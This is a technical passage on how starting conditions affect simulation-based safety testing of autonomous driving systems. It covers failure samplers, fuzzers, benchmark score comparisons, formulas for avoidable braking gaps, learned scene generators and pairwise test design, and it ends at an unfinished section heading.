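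The runs took three weeks on a computer cluster. The study's main aim was to find collisions faster, using a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random numbers into a plausible sample by removing noise in many small steps. Each sample is a series of 23 sensor errors, and the network receives the start state as an input. During training, the network generates a batch of error series, the simulator runs them, and the network then learns from the 10% that brought the two cars closest together. Repeating this makes the samples more likely to cause collisions.

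On the south road, 21% of the error series from the trained diffusion sampler caused a collision. Those from the cross-entropy method, an older technique that fits a bell curve to the worst cases found so far, caused none. On the other three roads, only 0.5% to 1.6% of the diffusion sampler's series caused a collision. Collisions are rarest on the south road, so these percentages reflect how well the sampler finds harmful sensor errors rather than how dangerous the starts are.

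The starts used in training later limited where the sampler could be used. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) builds a faster version of the sampler into a driving planner. At each time step, the planner generates 200 possible error series, simulates them, and chooses a path that stays as far as possible from the other car in the 40 most dangerous results. The nearest starting distance from the intersection in training was 35 m, so the planner can't generate new samples once the ego vehicle is closer than that. Instead, it reuses the last batch and brakes or accelerates according to the most cautious estimate of where the other car might be.

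The planner collided in 11 of 130,000 runs, while the Intelligent Driver Model, which it replaced, collided in 29. The older model's rate, 223 per million, is close to the 218 per million that an equal mix of the four roads would give. With either controller, about 86% of runs ended before the ego vehicle reached its destination, so longer episodes might produce more collisions.

This comparison shows that the planner helped, but not how much the lack of close-range training hurt the results. Measuring that would require a second planner with a sampler trained on closer starts. Wang and colleagues found a related problem when they tried to train one sampler for all four roads. Failures from the north soon dominated its training data, and it missed the kinds of collision that happen with cars from the other roads.

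### Noise and steering defaults can hide the effect of a start

If the sensor noise is harmful enough, changing the start makes no visible difference. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which a truck cuts in ahead of a car with a commercial driving system. The researchers trained a program to choose sensor noise that makes the system crash, and it succeeded in 87.7% of 1,000 training episodes. They then moved the cut-in point by 5 m in either direction, and all 100 episodes ended in a collision.

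The 5 m could still matter to the driving system despite that result, because a harder start can't raise a failure rate that is already 100%. To compare starts, a tester needs a noise level at which some episodes fail and many don't, ideally taken from measurements of the real sensors. The cut-in distance also takes effect during the run, so strictly this experiment changed the truck's behaviour and not its start.

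Other default settings can change a result just as much, even when the starts are identical. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) examined Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in CARLA. Its default controller sometimes ignores a driving model's steering commands and steers towards the next point on the route instead. The researchers switched off this override and repeated ten routes with UniAD and VAD, two neural networks that plan a path from camera images.

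With a different controller, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and it no longer completed any route successfully. VAD's score barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A simple program that ignored its cameras, drove at 5 m/s and steered towards the route had scored 48.57 with the default controller. Anyone who changed the starts and the controller together could easily attribute UniAD's drop to the starts, or conclude from VAD's score that neither change matters.

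### Different seed scenarios on the same map

Starts also affect tests that search for failures. A fuzzer is a program that repeatedly alters a set of seed scenarios and keeps the ones that seem closest to a failure. In *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yang, Zhou and Chen compared five fuzzers on three driving systems in CARLA.

The researchers generated two sets of 100 seed scenarios for each of two maps, using the same recipe with different random numbers. Each of the five fuzzers had 10 hours for each set. The researchers counted violations by the same rules for all five. Violations included collisions, running red lights, crossing lane markings, getting stuck and failing to reach the destination.

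In the most striking result, the fuzzer SAMOTA found 10 violations from the first set of seeds and 50 from the second when testing the driving system LMDrive on the map Town05. The fuzzers' ranking also changed with the seeds. On the same map, with the driving system InterFuser, ScenarioFuzz found more violations than DriveFuzz from the first set (70 to 62) but fewer from the second (61 to 64).

Most of the differences were much smaller. In 18 of the 25 pairs of results that differ only in the seed set, the larger count is no more than 20% above the smaller one. With InterFuser, DriveFuzz averaged 63 violations on both maps, and SAMOTA itself found between 25 and 28 from each of the four seed sets. Changing the map had a larger effect on some tools. TM-Fuzzer's average rose from 54 violations on Town01 to 116 on Town05, where wider roads let the tool place more cars around the ego vehicle.

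It is hard to say how much of the variation comes from the seeds, because each combination of fuzzer, driving system and seed set seems to have run only once. There were 50 combinations, and 50 runs of 10 hours account for the whole 500 hours or so. Fuzzers make random choices, so a second run from the same seeds would also give a different count. Separating the two causes would require repeating each combination several times and checking whether results differ more between seed sets than within them.

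The seeds were also very different from default traffic. In about half of the scenarios, another vehicle started within 40 m of the ego vehicle, and the closest started 5 m away. Yang and colleagues compared samples from one broad starting distribution, which can show whether a result is stable, but they did not test a narrow distribution for comparison.

### Recorded scenes and edited ones

Log-based simulators start from recorded traffic by default, and editing the recordings widens the range of starting conditions. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for the same planners on nuPlan's Val14 and on interPlan, whose edited scenes contain roadworks, accident sites, jaywalking pedestrians, stopped vehicles and difficult lane changes. Both benchmarks are scored from 0 to 100.

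| Planner | Val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, based on rules | 92.13 | 42 |
| SPDM, comparing 15 possible paths | 92.28 | 42.00 |
| SPDM, comparing 60 possible paths | 91.60 | 63.66 |
| TerraZero, trained in simulation | 94.19 | 70.87 |

The ranking error in the invented example also occurs in practice, with SPDM. The version with 15 paths scores slightly higher than the version with 60 on recorded scenes, so a developer who tested only on those scenes would choose it. On the edited scenes, the version with 60 paths scores more than 21 points higher.

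The score also rewards progress, comfort and obeying the rules, so it can fall without a rise in crashes. On a larger set of 335 edited scenes, TerraZero scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with 99.02 on Val14, and 67.1 for progress, compared with 92.91. Much of its lower total therefore reflects a car that got stuck or drove slowly.

The edits also change more than the starts. A parked car or a row of cones is part of the start state, but a pedestrian who walks into the road adds new behaviour, and some scenes require the ego vehicle to make a manoeuvre that the recorded driver never had to make. TerraZero also had an advantage because Wu and colleagues trained it on simulated roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers, which may explain its smaller fall. The other planners' results are a better guide to how a system first performs in situations its developers didn't prepare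 it for.

Tests that consist only of dangerous situations can give very high crash rates. *LaWanle* (2026) cites one in which the ego vehicle faces a collision with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. UniAD collided in 89% of those runs and VAD in 93%. Both systems handle such situations badly, but there are no matching figures for ordinary starts in the same scenes, so we can't tell how much the dangerous starts raised the crash rate. The figures are also not estimates of crash rates on the road, since real drives rarely include such encounters.

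### Policies trained from narrow starts

Research on simulated walking robots provides an older and more direct comparison. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, noted that common training environments begin every episode in nearly the same pose. They trained policies from those narrow starts and tested them from wider ones, in which each joint could begin anywhere within a chosen fraction of its full range. They also trained other policies from the wider starts. The scores are average rewards over 10 training runs, so they measure how well the robots walked, not how often they fell.

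A policy may score lower from wider starts because the task is harder or because it wasn't trained on them. Training separate policies on narrow and wide starts shows how much each factor contributes. Walker2D, a two-legged robot, scored 2,459 when trained and tested on narrow starts. When its joints could start anywhere in 30% of their range, a policy trained on those wider starts scored 2,358, while the policy trained on narrow starts scored 644. The task itself was therefore only slightly harder, and nearly all of the loss came from not having trained on the wider starts.

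When starts were drawn from the full joint range, the policy trained on that range scored 585 and the one trained on narrow starts scored 10. Most of the loss in this case came from the difficulty of the starts, and even the policy trained on them couldn't do well.

Another robot, HalfCheetah, was far less sensitive. Its narrowly trained policy scored 2,808 from the usual starts and 2,118 from the widest, still better than the 2,002 scored by the policy trained on the widest starts. Reda and colleagues think wide starts affected it little because it is stable on the ground and soon settles into similar positions wherever it begins. As with the racing car whose errors came in the last turn, the later part of the run matters more than the first step.

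*Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) also found that varied starts helped in training. A policy trained with random start states, tyres, paths and disturbances completed 75% of 100 simulated figure-of-eight runs under harsh conditions. Without random start states in training, the success rate fell to 46%. Leaving out either the random tyres or the random paths lowered the rate from 75% to 73%, and leaving out the disturbances raised it to 80%.

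The harsh tests varied the tyres and the disturbances, so this experiment measures the benefit of varying the starts during training. It can't show how the success rate changes when a tester widens the range of starts in the test. The two are related, though, because a policy trained only from the default starts may do well in a test that uses them and badly from other starts.

### Default settings against wider ones in highway-env

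No driving study seems to compare the same software on a simulator's default starts and on a wider distribution of starts, with everything else unchanged. Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology come closest. Both used highway-fast-v0 to test DQN, a learning method that estimates the average future reward of each action, and QR-DQN, which estimates the range of possible rewards.

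In *Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation*, Toadere (2025) trained four kinds of policy, including two cautious versions of QR-DQN, on three lanes with 50 other cars and the default vehicle density of 1. He trained each kind five times and ran every resulting policy for 1,000 episodes in each of five settings. The last column below is derived from the simulator's formula for placing cars.

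| Setting in the test | Crash rate, lowest to highest of the four kinds | Shortest possible gap at the start |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 5.7% to 20.4% | 15.4 m |
| Four lanes | 2.7% to 20.8% | 13.0 m |
| Six lanes | 2.6% to 20.8% | 9.0 m |
| Aggressive drivers | 13.0% to 25.0% | 15.4 m |
| Density of 1.5 | 81.4% to 86.8% | 8.6 m |

Changing the drivers' behaviour multiplied the crash rate by slightly more than 2 at most, while raising the traffic density multiplied it by 4 to 15. The ranking of the policies also changed. Plain DQN crashed most often in the training setting and least often in dense traffic, though by a small margin.

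The shorter gap at the first step does not explain the whole increase. The shortest possible gap on six lanes is almost the same as at a density of 1.5 on three lanes, yet crashes stayed rare on six lanes. Each lane has about one car every 98 m on six lanes, compared with one every 47 m at a density of 1.5 on three lanes. In the denser traffic, the ego vehicle has less room to change lanes throughout the run, and more of the other cars brake hard just after the reset.

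Raising the density from 1 to 1.5 also moves the starting distribution without widening it. Measured between centres, the nearest car starts 20.4 to 27.2 m ahead at a density of 1 and 13.6 to 18.1 m ahead at 1.5. These ranges don't overlap, so a result from one setting provides no direct evidence about what happens at the nearest-car distances in the other.

Zwetsloot (2025), in *Evaluating the robustness of DQN and QR-DQN under domain randomization*, did widen the settings. Domain randomisation means varying a simulator's properties from one episode to the next, usually in training. One of his tests drew between 5 and 10 cars per lane, instead of the default 7. Another also varied the number of lanes from 2 to 6, the density from 0.7 to 1.3, and how willingly other drivers move over for a faster car.

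Policies trained on the default settings did not crash more often when all four properties varied in testing. DQN crashed in an average of 6.2 out of 10 runs with the default settings, 4.8 when the number of cars varied, and 3.4 when all four properties varied. The averages for QR-DQN were 2.8, 3.8 and 2.4. Each average covers five trained policies with 10 runs each, and the standard errors range from 0.7 to 1.7 crashes, so only DQN's fall from 6.2 to 3.4 is large enough to take seriously.

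Zwetsloot attributes the lower rate to the easy conditions in the wider ranges. A density below 1 leaves more room, and the default drivers are the least willing to move over. In any case, only some of the four properties affect the start near the ego vehicle. Adding traffic lengthens the line without moving the nearest cars, and the drivers' willingness to change lane is part of their behaviour, not of the start.

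Training on varied settings had mixed results. When the number of cars varied, QR-DQN policies trained with 8 or 9 cars per lane crashed in 1.6 runs out of 10, compared with 3.8 for those trained on the default. Varying all four properties in training made little difference. QR-DQN policies trained this way crashed in 2.2 runs out of 10, compared with 2.4 for those trained on the default, and DQN policies crashed in 3.8, compared with 3.4.

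Widening the distribution of starting conditions can lower the average crash rate even when it adds dangerous starts, if it adds more easy ones. Suppose a traffic density of 1.3 on two lanes caused a crash in every run but came up in only 5% of runs. Those crashes would add 5 percentage points to the average, and the easier settings could lower it by more than that. To see the problem, a tester would have to calculate the crash rate separately for each combination of density and lane count.

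## Choosing wider starts that are possible and avoidable

A tester who widens the starting distribution adds useless starts along with useful ones. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s towards a standing car, and the tester draws the gap evenly between 0 and 150 m. In about 38% of those starts, even an alert driver with good brakes couldn't stop in time. Careful and careless systems that rely on braking would both hit the car, so these crashes raise the failure rate without helping the tester tell good software from bad. Other starts are too easy to reveal anything, and some could never occur on a road.

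### The gap a driver needs

If the car ahead holds its speed, the shortest gap from which braking can prevent a crash is

$$g_{\min} = c\,t + \frac{c^2}{2b}$$

where $c$ is the closing speed, $t$ the reaction time and $b$ the strongest possible braking. The gap shrinks by $ct$ before the brakes take effect, then by $c^2/2b$ while the ego vehicle slows to the other car's speed.

An ego vehicle that travels at 25 m/s, reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs a gap of 12.5 + 44.6 m, or about 57 m, to stop behind a stationary car. If the car ahead holds 21 m/s, the ego vehicle needs a gap of only 2 + 1.1 m, or about 3 m, to avoid hitting it.

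A single limit on time to collision can't replace this calculation. When the time to collision is 2 seconds, the standing car is 50 m away and braking can't prevent a crash. With the same time to collision, the car moving at 21 m/s is 8 m away, and braking at 1.3 m/s² would avoid one.

The required gap also depends on what the other car does next and on the road surface. The middle column below uses the same rule as SUMO's safe distance, and the last column assumes a friction coefficient of 0.3, which limits braking to 2.9 m/s².

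| Speed of the car ahead | It holds its speed, dry road | It brakes at 7 m/s² from the first step, dry road | It holds its speed, slippery road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 57 m | 57 m | 119 m |
| 10 m/s | 24 m | 50 m | 46 m |
| 15 m/s | 12 m | 41 m | 22 m |
| 21 m/s | 3 m | 26 m | 5 m |

The shortest gap in highway-v0 is 13 m, behind a car at 21 m/s. That is four times the gap the ego vehicle needs if the other car holds its speed, but half the gap it needs if the other car immediately brakes hard. A tester has to specify how the other drivers behave before deciding whether a crash is avoidable from a given start.

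The reaction time and braking should be those of a competent reference driver, not the system under test. If a system takes 1.5 seconds to react, it needs 82 m to stop behind the standing car. A tester who used that figure would discard every start between 57 and 82 m as unavoidable, and would lose the evidence that the system is too slow.

The most informative starts are just beyond the limit, where a good driver can avoid the crash but has little room for error. The braking that a start demands shows how close it is to the limit:

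$$b_{\text{req}} = \frac{c^2}{2\,(g - c\,t)}$$

A standing car demands 7 m/s² from 57 m and 3.5 m/s² from 102 m. For a car at 21 m/s, the same two levels of braking correspond to gaps of 3.1 and 4.3 m. The second range is only about 1 m wide, so a tester who drew gaps evenly from 0 to 150 m would hit it less than 1% of the time. It is better to draw the demanded braking and calculate the gap from it:

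```python
import random

def draw_start(ego_speed=25.0, reaction=0.5):
    lead_speed = random.uniform(0, 21)   # m/s
    braking = random.uniform(2, 7)       # m/s², demanded by the start
    c = ego_speed - lead_speed
    gap = c * reaction + c**2 / (2 * braking)
    return lead_speed, gap
```

Starts that require braking at less than about 1 m/s² are trivial tests of emergency braking. Every start in highway-v0 is in this group if the other cars hold their speeds. The test should keep some trivial starts because they can reveal other faults, such as braking for no reason, but thousands more add little.

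Testers disagree about whether to keep starts that make a collision unavoidable. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, describes a study that removed them because its researchers considered them meaningless. Song and colleagues think such starts can still be relevant. One reason is that the driver may still be able to reduce the impact speed. If a standing car is 40 m away, the reference driver still hits it, but at 15.5 m/s instead of 25 m/s. Testers can put these starts in a separate set and score them by impact speed, so that they don't inflate the count of avoidable crashes.

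### Swerving, slippery roads and several vehicles

Some starts that count as unavoidable under the braking formula can be avoided by steering. Suppose the ego vehicle has to move 2 m sideways to clear a standing car, and its tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². Moving over and straightening out takes about 1.3 seconds. At 25 m/s, the ego vehicle covers 44 m during the reaction time and this manoeuvre, but it needs 57 m to stop. A start at 50 m is therefore avoidable if the next lane is clear.

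Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, while the distance for a swerve grows in proportion to speed. With these figures, above about 18 m/s, swerving needs less room than braking. The estimate is slightly optimistic because it leaves out the time the steering takes to build up.

On a slippery road, a tester who keeps the dry braking figure makes the opposite mistake, treating standing cars between 57 and 119 m away as avoidable by braking when the ego vehicle could not stop in time. Swerving would still avoid a car at least about 54 m away. Braking and steering share the tyres' grip, so the ego vehicle can't do both at full strength, and grip may vary along the road. The tester should measure the limits in braking and steering trials in the simulator itself.

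Checking one pair of vehicles at a time can also miss a start from which a collision is unavoidable. Suppose the standing car is 60 m ahead, the lanes on both sides are full, and another car is 5 m behind the ego vehicle, also at 25 m/s. The ego vehicle can stop in 60 m by braking at 6.6 m/s², but the car behind needs a gap of about 10 m to avoid hitting it, even if its driver reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². The ego vehicle will therefore either hit the standing car or be hit from behind, although each pair passes when checked alone.

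A more general definition of an avoidable start comes from control theory. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, define the maximal safe set as all states from which some way of driving prevents failure indefinitely. Let $m(s)$ be the safety margin in state $s$, which becomes negative when the car hits something or leaves the road. The value of a state is

$$V(s) = \min\{\,m(s),\ \max_a V(s')\,\}$$

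where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the car will have from then on if it takes the best action at every step. A start is avoidable when this value is zero or more.

Calculating the value exactly is practical only for small problems. Oh and colleagues report that the best grid methods can handle about six continuous variables, and a scene with three moving cars has more. Instead, they trained a neural network to estimate the value for a racing car. Choosing safe actions from that estimate alone gave unsatisfactory results, so they also used a separately trained emergency driving policy. A learned value can help sort starts, but it doesn't prove that a start is hopeless.

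Trying many manoeuvres in the simulator is simpler. PDM-Closed, a planner in the nuPlan comparison, similarly simulates combinations of sideways positions and following behaviours, then picks the best-scoring path. To check a start, the tester can combine ten levels of braking with eleven sideways positions and run all 110 manoeuvres. If any of them avoids a collision, the start is avoidable in that simulator. If all of them fail, an untried manoeuvre might still work, so "no escape found" is a more accurate label than "unavoidable".

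The manoeuvres must not rely on information that a driver wouldn't have, so each should begin only after the hazard becomes visible and the reaction time has passed. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van after one second, a swerve that begins at the first time step doesn't show that a driver could have avoided the collision.

### Widening the ranges by hand

The most direct way to make new starts is to take the missing variables from the crash-type comparison and give each one a wider range. The tester then knows exactly what the new distribution contains and can calculate the probability of every start. Because the tester writes the ranges by hand, they can also include situations that nobody has recorded, such as a stopped car just past a hill crest on a wet road.

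Drawing each starting value independently can produce impossible combinations, so the tester should choose the road and its friction first, then speeds that suit them, and finally the gaps. In a curve of radius $R$, tyres can hold a car on its path only up to a speed of about $\sqrt{\mu g R}$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 50 m radius and a coefficient of 0.8, that is about 20 m/s. A car that starts there at 25 m/s will slide wide whatever the driver does. This could happen on a real road, but it belongs with the hopeless starts unless the car has room to run wide.

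A tester who moves a car in highway-v0 also has to clear any vehicles in the way, update the moved car's lane and target speed, and produce a new first observation. If the tester slows a car to 5 m/s without updating its target speed, the car will immediately accelerate back to the old target speed.

Hand-written rules become harder to maintain as scenes grow. *SceneGen* (Tan, Wong and colleagues, 2021) describes rules such as keeping pedestrians on the pavement and vehicles on lane centrelines. These are reasonable for ordinary traffic but exclude jaywalkers and cars halfway through a lane change. Tuning the rules for each new place also takes time and expertise.

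### Drawing gaps and speeds from road data

Real driving data can supply the links between speeds and gaps that independent ranges leave out. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, used about 8,200 hours of motorway-speed driving from two Michigan projects. Their simulator was a version of highway-env with three lanes. For each lane, their method builds the start state as follows:

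1. Place the first car at a random position in the first 50 m of the lane, and draw its speed from the speeds in the data.
2. Decide whether this car is following another one. The probability is 0.68.
3. If it is, draw the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed together, from records of drivers travelling at the same speed.
4. If it isn't, place the next car 115 to 165 m ahead and draw its speed from all the speeds in the data.
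5. Repeat from step 2 with the new car.
6. Reject any start that leads to an immediate collision, and draw again.

For example, if the first car is 20 m along the lane at 30 m/s, step 3 might draw a distance of 35 m and a speed difference of −2 m/s. The next car then starts at 55 m and travels at 28 m/s. Drawing the two values together matters because drivers closing quickly on another car are likely to keep different distances from those following steadily.

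Yan and colleagues developed this method to shorten the warm-up before the traffic becomes realistic. They tested one driving model in their simulated traffic and in SUMO's, with 5 million runs of 400 m in each. The model crashed 276 times in their traffic and never in SUMO's. Their simulated drivers also behaved differently from SUMO's throughout each run, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the crashes came from the starts.

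Yan and colleagues kept only records from dry roads in daylight at 20 to 40 m/s, so their starts contain no standing cars or slippery roads. Their method puts every car in the centre of its lane. It also fills each lane separately, so it does not reproduce any tendency drivers have to avoid travelling side by side.

The tester should apply the braking and manoeuvre checks as well as rejecting immediate collisions, because a crash can be unavoidable even when the cars do not touch at the first step. For example, if two cars are 5 m apart with a closing speed of 10 m/s, the rear car needs 12 m to avoid a crash. Drawing a start takes almost no computation compared with running an episode, so the tester can draw 10 million starts and simulate only the demanding ones. If one draw in 10,000 requires more than 3.5 m/s² and passes the checks, this gives 1,000 useful starts.

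### Learned scene generators

A scene generator is a neural network that learns from recordings how to arrange road users on a map. Tan and colleagues' SceneGen takes the ego vehicle's state and a detailed map, then adds road users one at a time. For each one, it samples a type (vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist), then a position, then a size and heading, and finally a velocity. Each sample depends on the earlier ones and on the road users already in the scene. SceneGen stops when it samples a "stop" symbol instead of another road user.

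SceneGen doesn't restrict positions to lane centrelines, so it can produce positions that a lane-based rule would exclude. A tester can also multiply the probabilities of all the draws to get the probability density of a whole scene, which is needed for importance sampling.

Tan and colleagues compared generated scenes with real ones using a distance that is 0 when two distributions match. On their own dataset, SceneGen scored 0.11 on a broad set of traffic features, compared with 0.38 for a rule-based method. The rule-based method did slightly better on vehicle headings, scoring 0.07 to SceneGen's 0.08. Simple rules can therefore work well for variables, such as heading, that the lane largely determines.

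TrafficGen places vehicles and then generates their paths (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*). Many later generators use diffusion, the noise-removal method that also generated sensor errors in the intersection tests. *Path Diffuser* (2025) presents a diffusion generator that needs only a map, not a recording of what the vehicles did before the start.

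*Top-down Traffic Scenario Generation via Joint Initial-Goal Diffusion and Trajectory Infilling* (Lee, Pant and Fischmeister, 2026) describes a method that generates each road user's start and destination together, then fills in the path between them. The destination helps a tester understand why a car is where it is, for example because it is about to turn. The method reduced the mismatch with real speeds by 55.3% compared with the next-best method. Its start states contain positions, speeds and types but no separate headings, so the tester has to take the heading from the lane or the path. The method is therefore unsuitable for starts in which a car is sliding or badly angled.

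These scores measure how closely generated scenes resemble recorded traffic, which contains few near-crashes, so a better score doesn't mean more dangerous starts. Lee and colleagues describe guidance, a technique that pushes each noise-removal step towards scenes with a chosen property. A tester could use it to generate starts with short gaps. However, guided scenes no longer follow the learned distribution, and a diffusion model doesn't supply the probability of a scene as directly as SceneGen does.

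Some generators also control the traffic after the start. *SceneDiffuser++* (2025) warns that its predecessor used a single model for the ego vehicle and all other road users, which could make them cooperate unrealistically. A safety tester can avoid this by taking only the start state from the generator and controlling the other road users with a separate model.

### Letting another policy drive into danger

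A tester can also let a different driving policy create a dangerous situation and give control to the system under test at that moment. Oh and colleagues did something similar in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa. After a crash, the simulator puts the car back on the track at a standstill, which is a trivial start because the car stays safe by not moving.

They wanted to train a safety filter, a program that corrects a driver's steering and pedals before a crash becomes unavoidable. Each training episode therefore began with two preparatory phases:

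1. A trained policy drives for up to 25 seconds. In 60% of episodes it tries to overtake, and in the rest it drives for speed and ignores other cars. This phase can end early near an opponent or under heavy braking.
2. The car then takes harmful actions, random actions or a mixture of both. In 40% of episodes it also holds full throttle, like a driver who misses a braking point.
3. Once the learned value of the current state and action falls below a threshold, the second phase has a 20% chance of ending at each step. Training begins from the state the car has reached.

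The car reaches each start by driving, so its speed, rotation and tyre slip are physically consistent with one another, which is hard to arrange by hand. The preparatory driving also gives systems that keep a memory a recent history, if the tester feeds them the observations from before the handover.

The method is slow in a simulator that runs in real time. Training took more than three weeks, most of it spent on the two preparatory phases. A tester could save the dangerous states and reuse them for every system if the simulator can restore the full physical state.

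Oh and colleagues used these starts for training, so their study doesn't measure how well the method finds faults in a test. The car may also continue for several steps after the value falls below the threshold, and failure may already be unavoidable from some starts. The probability of each start is hard to calculate because it depends on everything that happened before it.

Which car the temporary policy controls also matters. If it drives the ego vehicle into a bend at full throttle, the developers of the system under test can reasonably object that their software would never have done that. That objection doesn't apply if the policy controls another car, which cuts in or brakes while the ego vehicle drives normally.

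### Mixing random and recorded starts

TerraZero, the simulator whose planner appeared in the nuPlan comparison, can use recorded starts, random placement or a mixture of the two. In the mixed mode, Wu and colleagues set the probability that each simulated environment uses random placement rather than the first moment of a recording. Each scene uses only one method, so a recorded car never shares a scene with a randomly placed learning agent.

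Recorded and random starts complement each other. Recordings contain coherent moving traffic that random placement would rarely produce, such as a car entering a motorway at full speed. Random placement can put more road users on a map than the recording contained. TerraZero can also add crashed cars in four arrangements, including a rear-end chain and a side-on collision. Ordinary recordings seldom include stationary vehicles like these.

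Random placement still covers a narrow range of starts. Wu and colleagues place each road user on a lane, at low speed and facing the direction of travel, and try again if it would overlap another road user. They exclude lanes inside junctions with traffic lights. Neither kind of start therefore guarantees that a test will include a car travelling at 25 m/s with an 8 m gap ahead. To guarantee one, a tester would have to add a third group of hand-made starts and audit the mixture as they would a default.

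Wu and colleagues used only random placement to train the planners they reported, so their results don't show whether mixing helps. The practical argument for mixing in testing is that the tester can add dangerous starts while keeping ordinary ones, and knows the share of each.

### Realistic cases in unrealistic proportions

Song and colleagues compared 1,049 simulated collisions with 282 real ones that companies had reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The simulated collisions came from DeepScenario, a public dataset whose developers searched for scenarios in which the Apollo driving software crashed. The real collisions all happened with the automated system switched on.

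| Feature | Simulated collisions | Real collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 49% | 5% |
| Rear-end collision | 41% | 63% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 10% | 0.4% |
| Unusual road condition, such as roadworks | 0% | 3% |

The proportions are very different, but many individual cases match. After removing duplicates, Song and colleagues had 24 kinds of simulated collision, and 17 of them matched a real collision in weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and collision type.

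This is a weak test of realism for start states because it ignores speeds and gaps, so a rear-end collision at 3 m/s counts the same as one at 25 m/s. The simulated set also used only two kinds of weather and two kinds of lighting, and it contained six types of collision. All 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 possible combinations occurred.

Most of the unmatched cases were in the rain, and several involved pedestrians. These cases may be unrealistic, or realistic but missing from a sample of 282 crashes. The real proportions also depend on where and when companies chose to drive, which the reports don't show.

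The simulator can be unrealistic even when the start is plausible. DeepScenario's lead developer told Song and colleagues that vehicles could fly into the air after a collision and that the weather changed instantly. Song and colleagues recommend using several simulators. For important failures, a tester can repeat the same start in a second simulator. If only one simulator produces the crash, the tester should check that simulator's physics before blaming the driving software.

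The events leading up to a start must also be plausible. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s on a straight, clear road with a standing car 60 m ahead. Four seconds earlier, the ego vehicle would have been 160 m from that car, and a working system would probably have started to slow down. The start becomes plausible if another car blocked the view until it moved out of the way, or if a crest in the road hid the standing car. The tester should include that other car or crest in the scene, because it determines what the system could have seen.

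Wide ranges can produce failures that are very unlikely on real roads. Engineers have limited time, and a change that fixes a bizarre case could make the car brake too often in normal traffic, so it makes sense to rank failures by how often cars are likely to encounter the starts that cause them. Rare starts should still stay in the test, and the tester can give them a small weight when estimating the failure rate on real roads.

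Weighting works only if the tester can estimate how rare a start is, and recordings provide weak evidence about events they don't contain. If a situation never appears in 8,200 hours of driving, the usual 95% bound shows only that it happens less than about once in 2,700 hours under similar conditions. At that rate, 1,000 cars driving at once would meet it about every 2.7 hours. When the data can't support a weight, the tester can report the failure separately, with the bound on how often its start might occur.

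## Searching the wider space for failures

A widened starting distribution contains far more starts than a tester can run. Suppose eight variables describe a start: the gap, the speeds of two cars, the ego vehicle's sideways offset and heading, the friction, the distance at which the hazard becomes visible, and the position of a third car. Ten values of each give 100 million starts. *DriveFuzz* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that one run of a complete driving system in CARLA took 150 seconds on average. At that rate, a single simulator would need about 475 years to run every start. A simple simulator that completed 1,000 runs a second would need 28 hours, but four more variables would raise that to 32 years.

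A grid also leaves gaps between its values. Kim and colleagues found a fault in Autoware, an open-source driving system, that appears when a stationary object partly blocks a junction 14.6 to 15.26 m from the ego vehicle's starting position. Autoware measures the distance from the car's centre without accounting for its size, so the edge of the bumper hits the object as the car turns. Ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 150 m are almost 17 m apart, and none falls in this 66 cm range.

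Testers therefore either spread a limited number of starts over the space or use the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones.

### Spreading a limited number of starts

Stratified sampling divides each variable's range into equal parts and draws from every part. In one version, Latin hypercube sampling, a tester who can do 100 runs splits each of the eight ranges into 100 parts and draws one value from each part. The tester then shuffles each variable's list of values separately and combines the first value from every list into the first start, the second values into the second start, and so on. If the tester instead chose 100 starts independently at random, about 37 of the 100 parts of each range would stay empty.

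The method spreads samples evenly across each variable separately, so two dangerous values may still never occur together. It also can't make up for too few runs. If the dangerous region fills one ten-thousandth of the space, a set of 100 runs has about a 99% chance of missing it.

Combinatorial testing controls the combinations directly. Its most common form, pairwise testing, includes every pair of values from two different variables at least once. Four variables with three values each have 81 full combinations, but nine runs are enough to cover all 54 pairs:

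| Run | Hazard | Road | Surface | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing car | Straight | Dry | Day |
| 2 | Standing car | Curve | Wet | Dusk |
| 3 | Standing car | Hill crest | Icy | Night |
| 4 | Cut-in | Straight | Wet | Night |
| 5 | Cut-in | Curve | Icy | Day |
| 6 | Cut-in | Hill crest | Dry | Dusk |
| 7 | Pedestrian | Straight | Icy | Dusk |
| 8 | Pedestrian | Curve | Dry | Night |
| 9 | Pedestrian | Hill crest | Wet | Day |

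The saving grows with the number of variables. For the eight variables with ten values each, 121 runs can cover every pair.

The nine runs in the table cover only a third of the three-way combinations, and they leave out a standing car beyond a hill crest on a wet road. Covering every three-way combination takes 27 runs. One difficult value can also hide the effect of another. If ice makes the car slide off the road immediately in run 3, the run doesn't test how the system handles a standing car at night.

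Pairwise testing needs a short list of values for each variable, so the tester has to divide gaps and speeds into ranges and draw a number within each. The tester also has to list impossible pairs to leave out. Both methods fix all the starts before the first run, which makes the tests easy to run in parallel and to report, but the tester can't follow up a near miss.

### Growing a tree of vehicle positions

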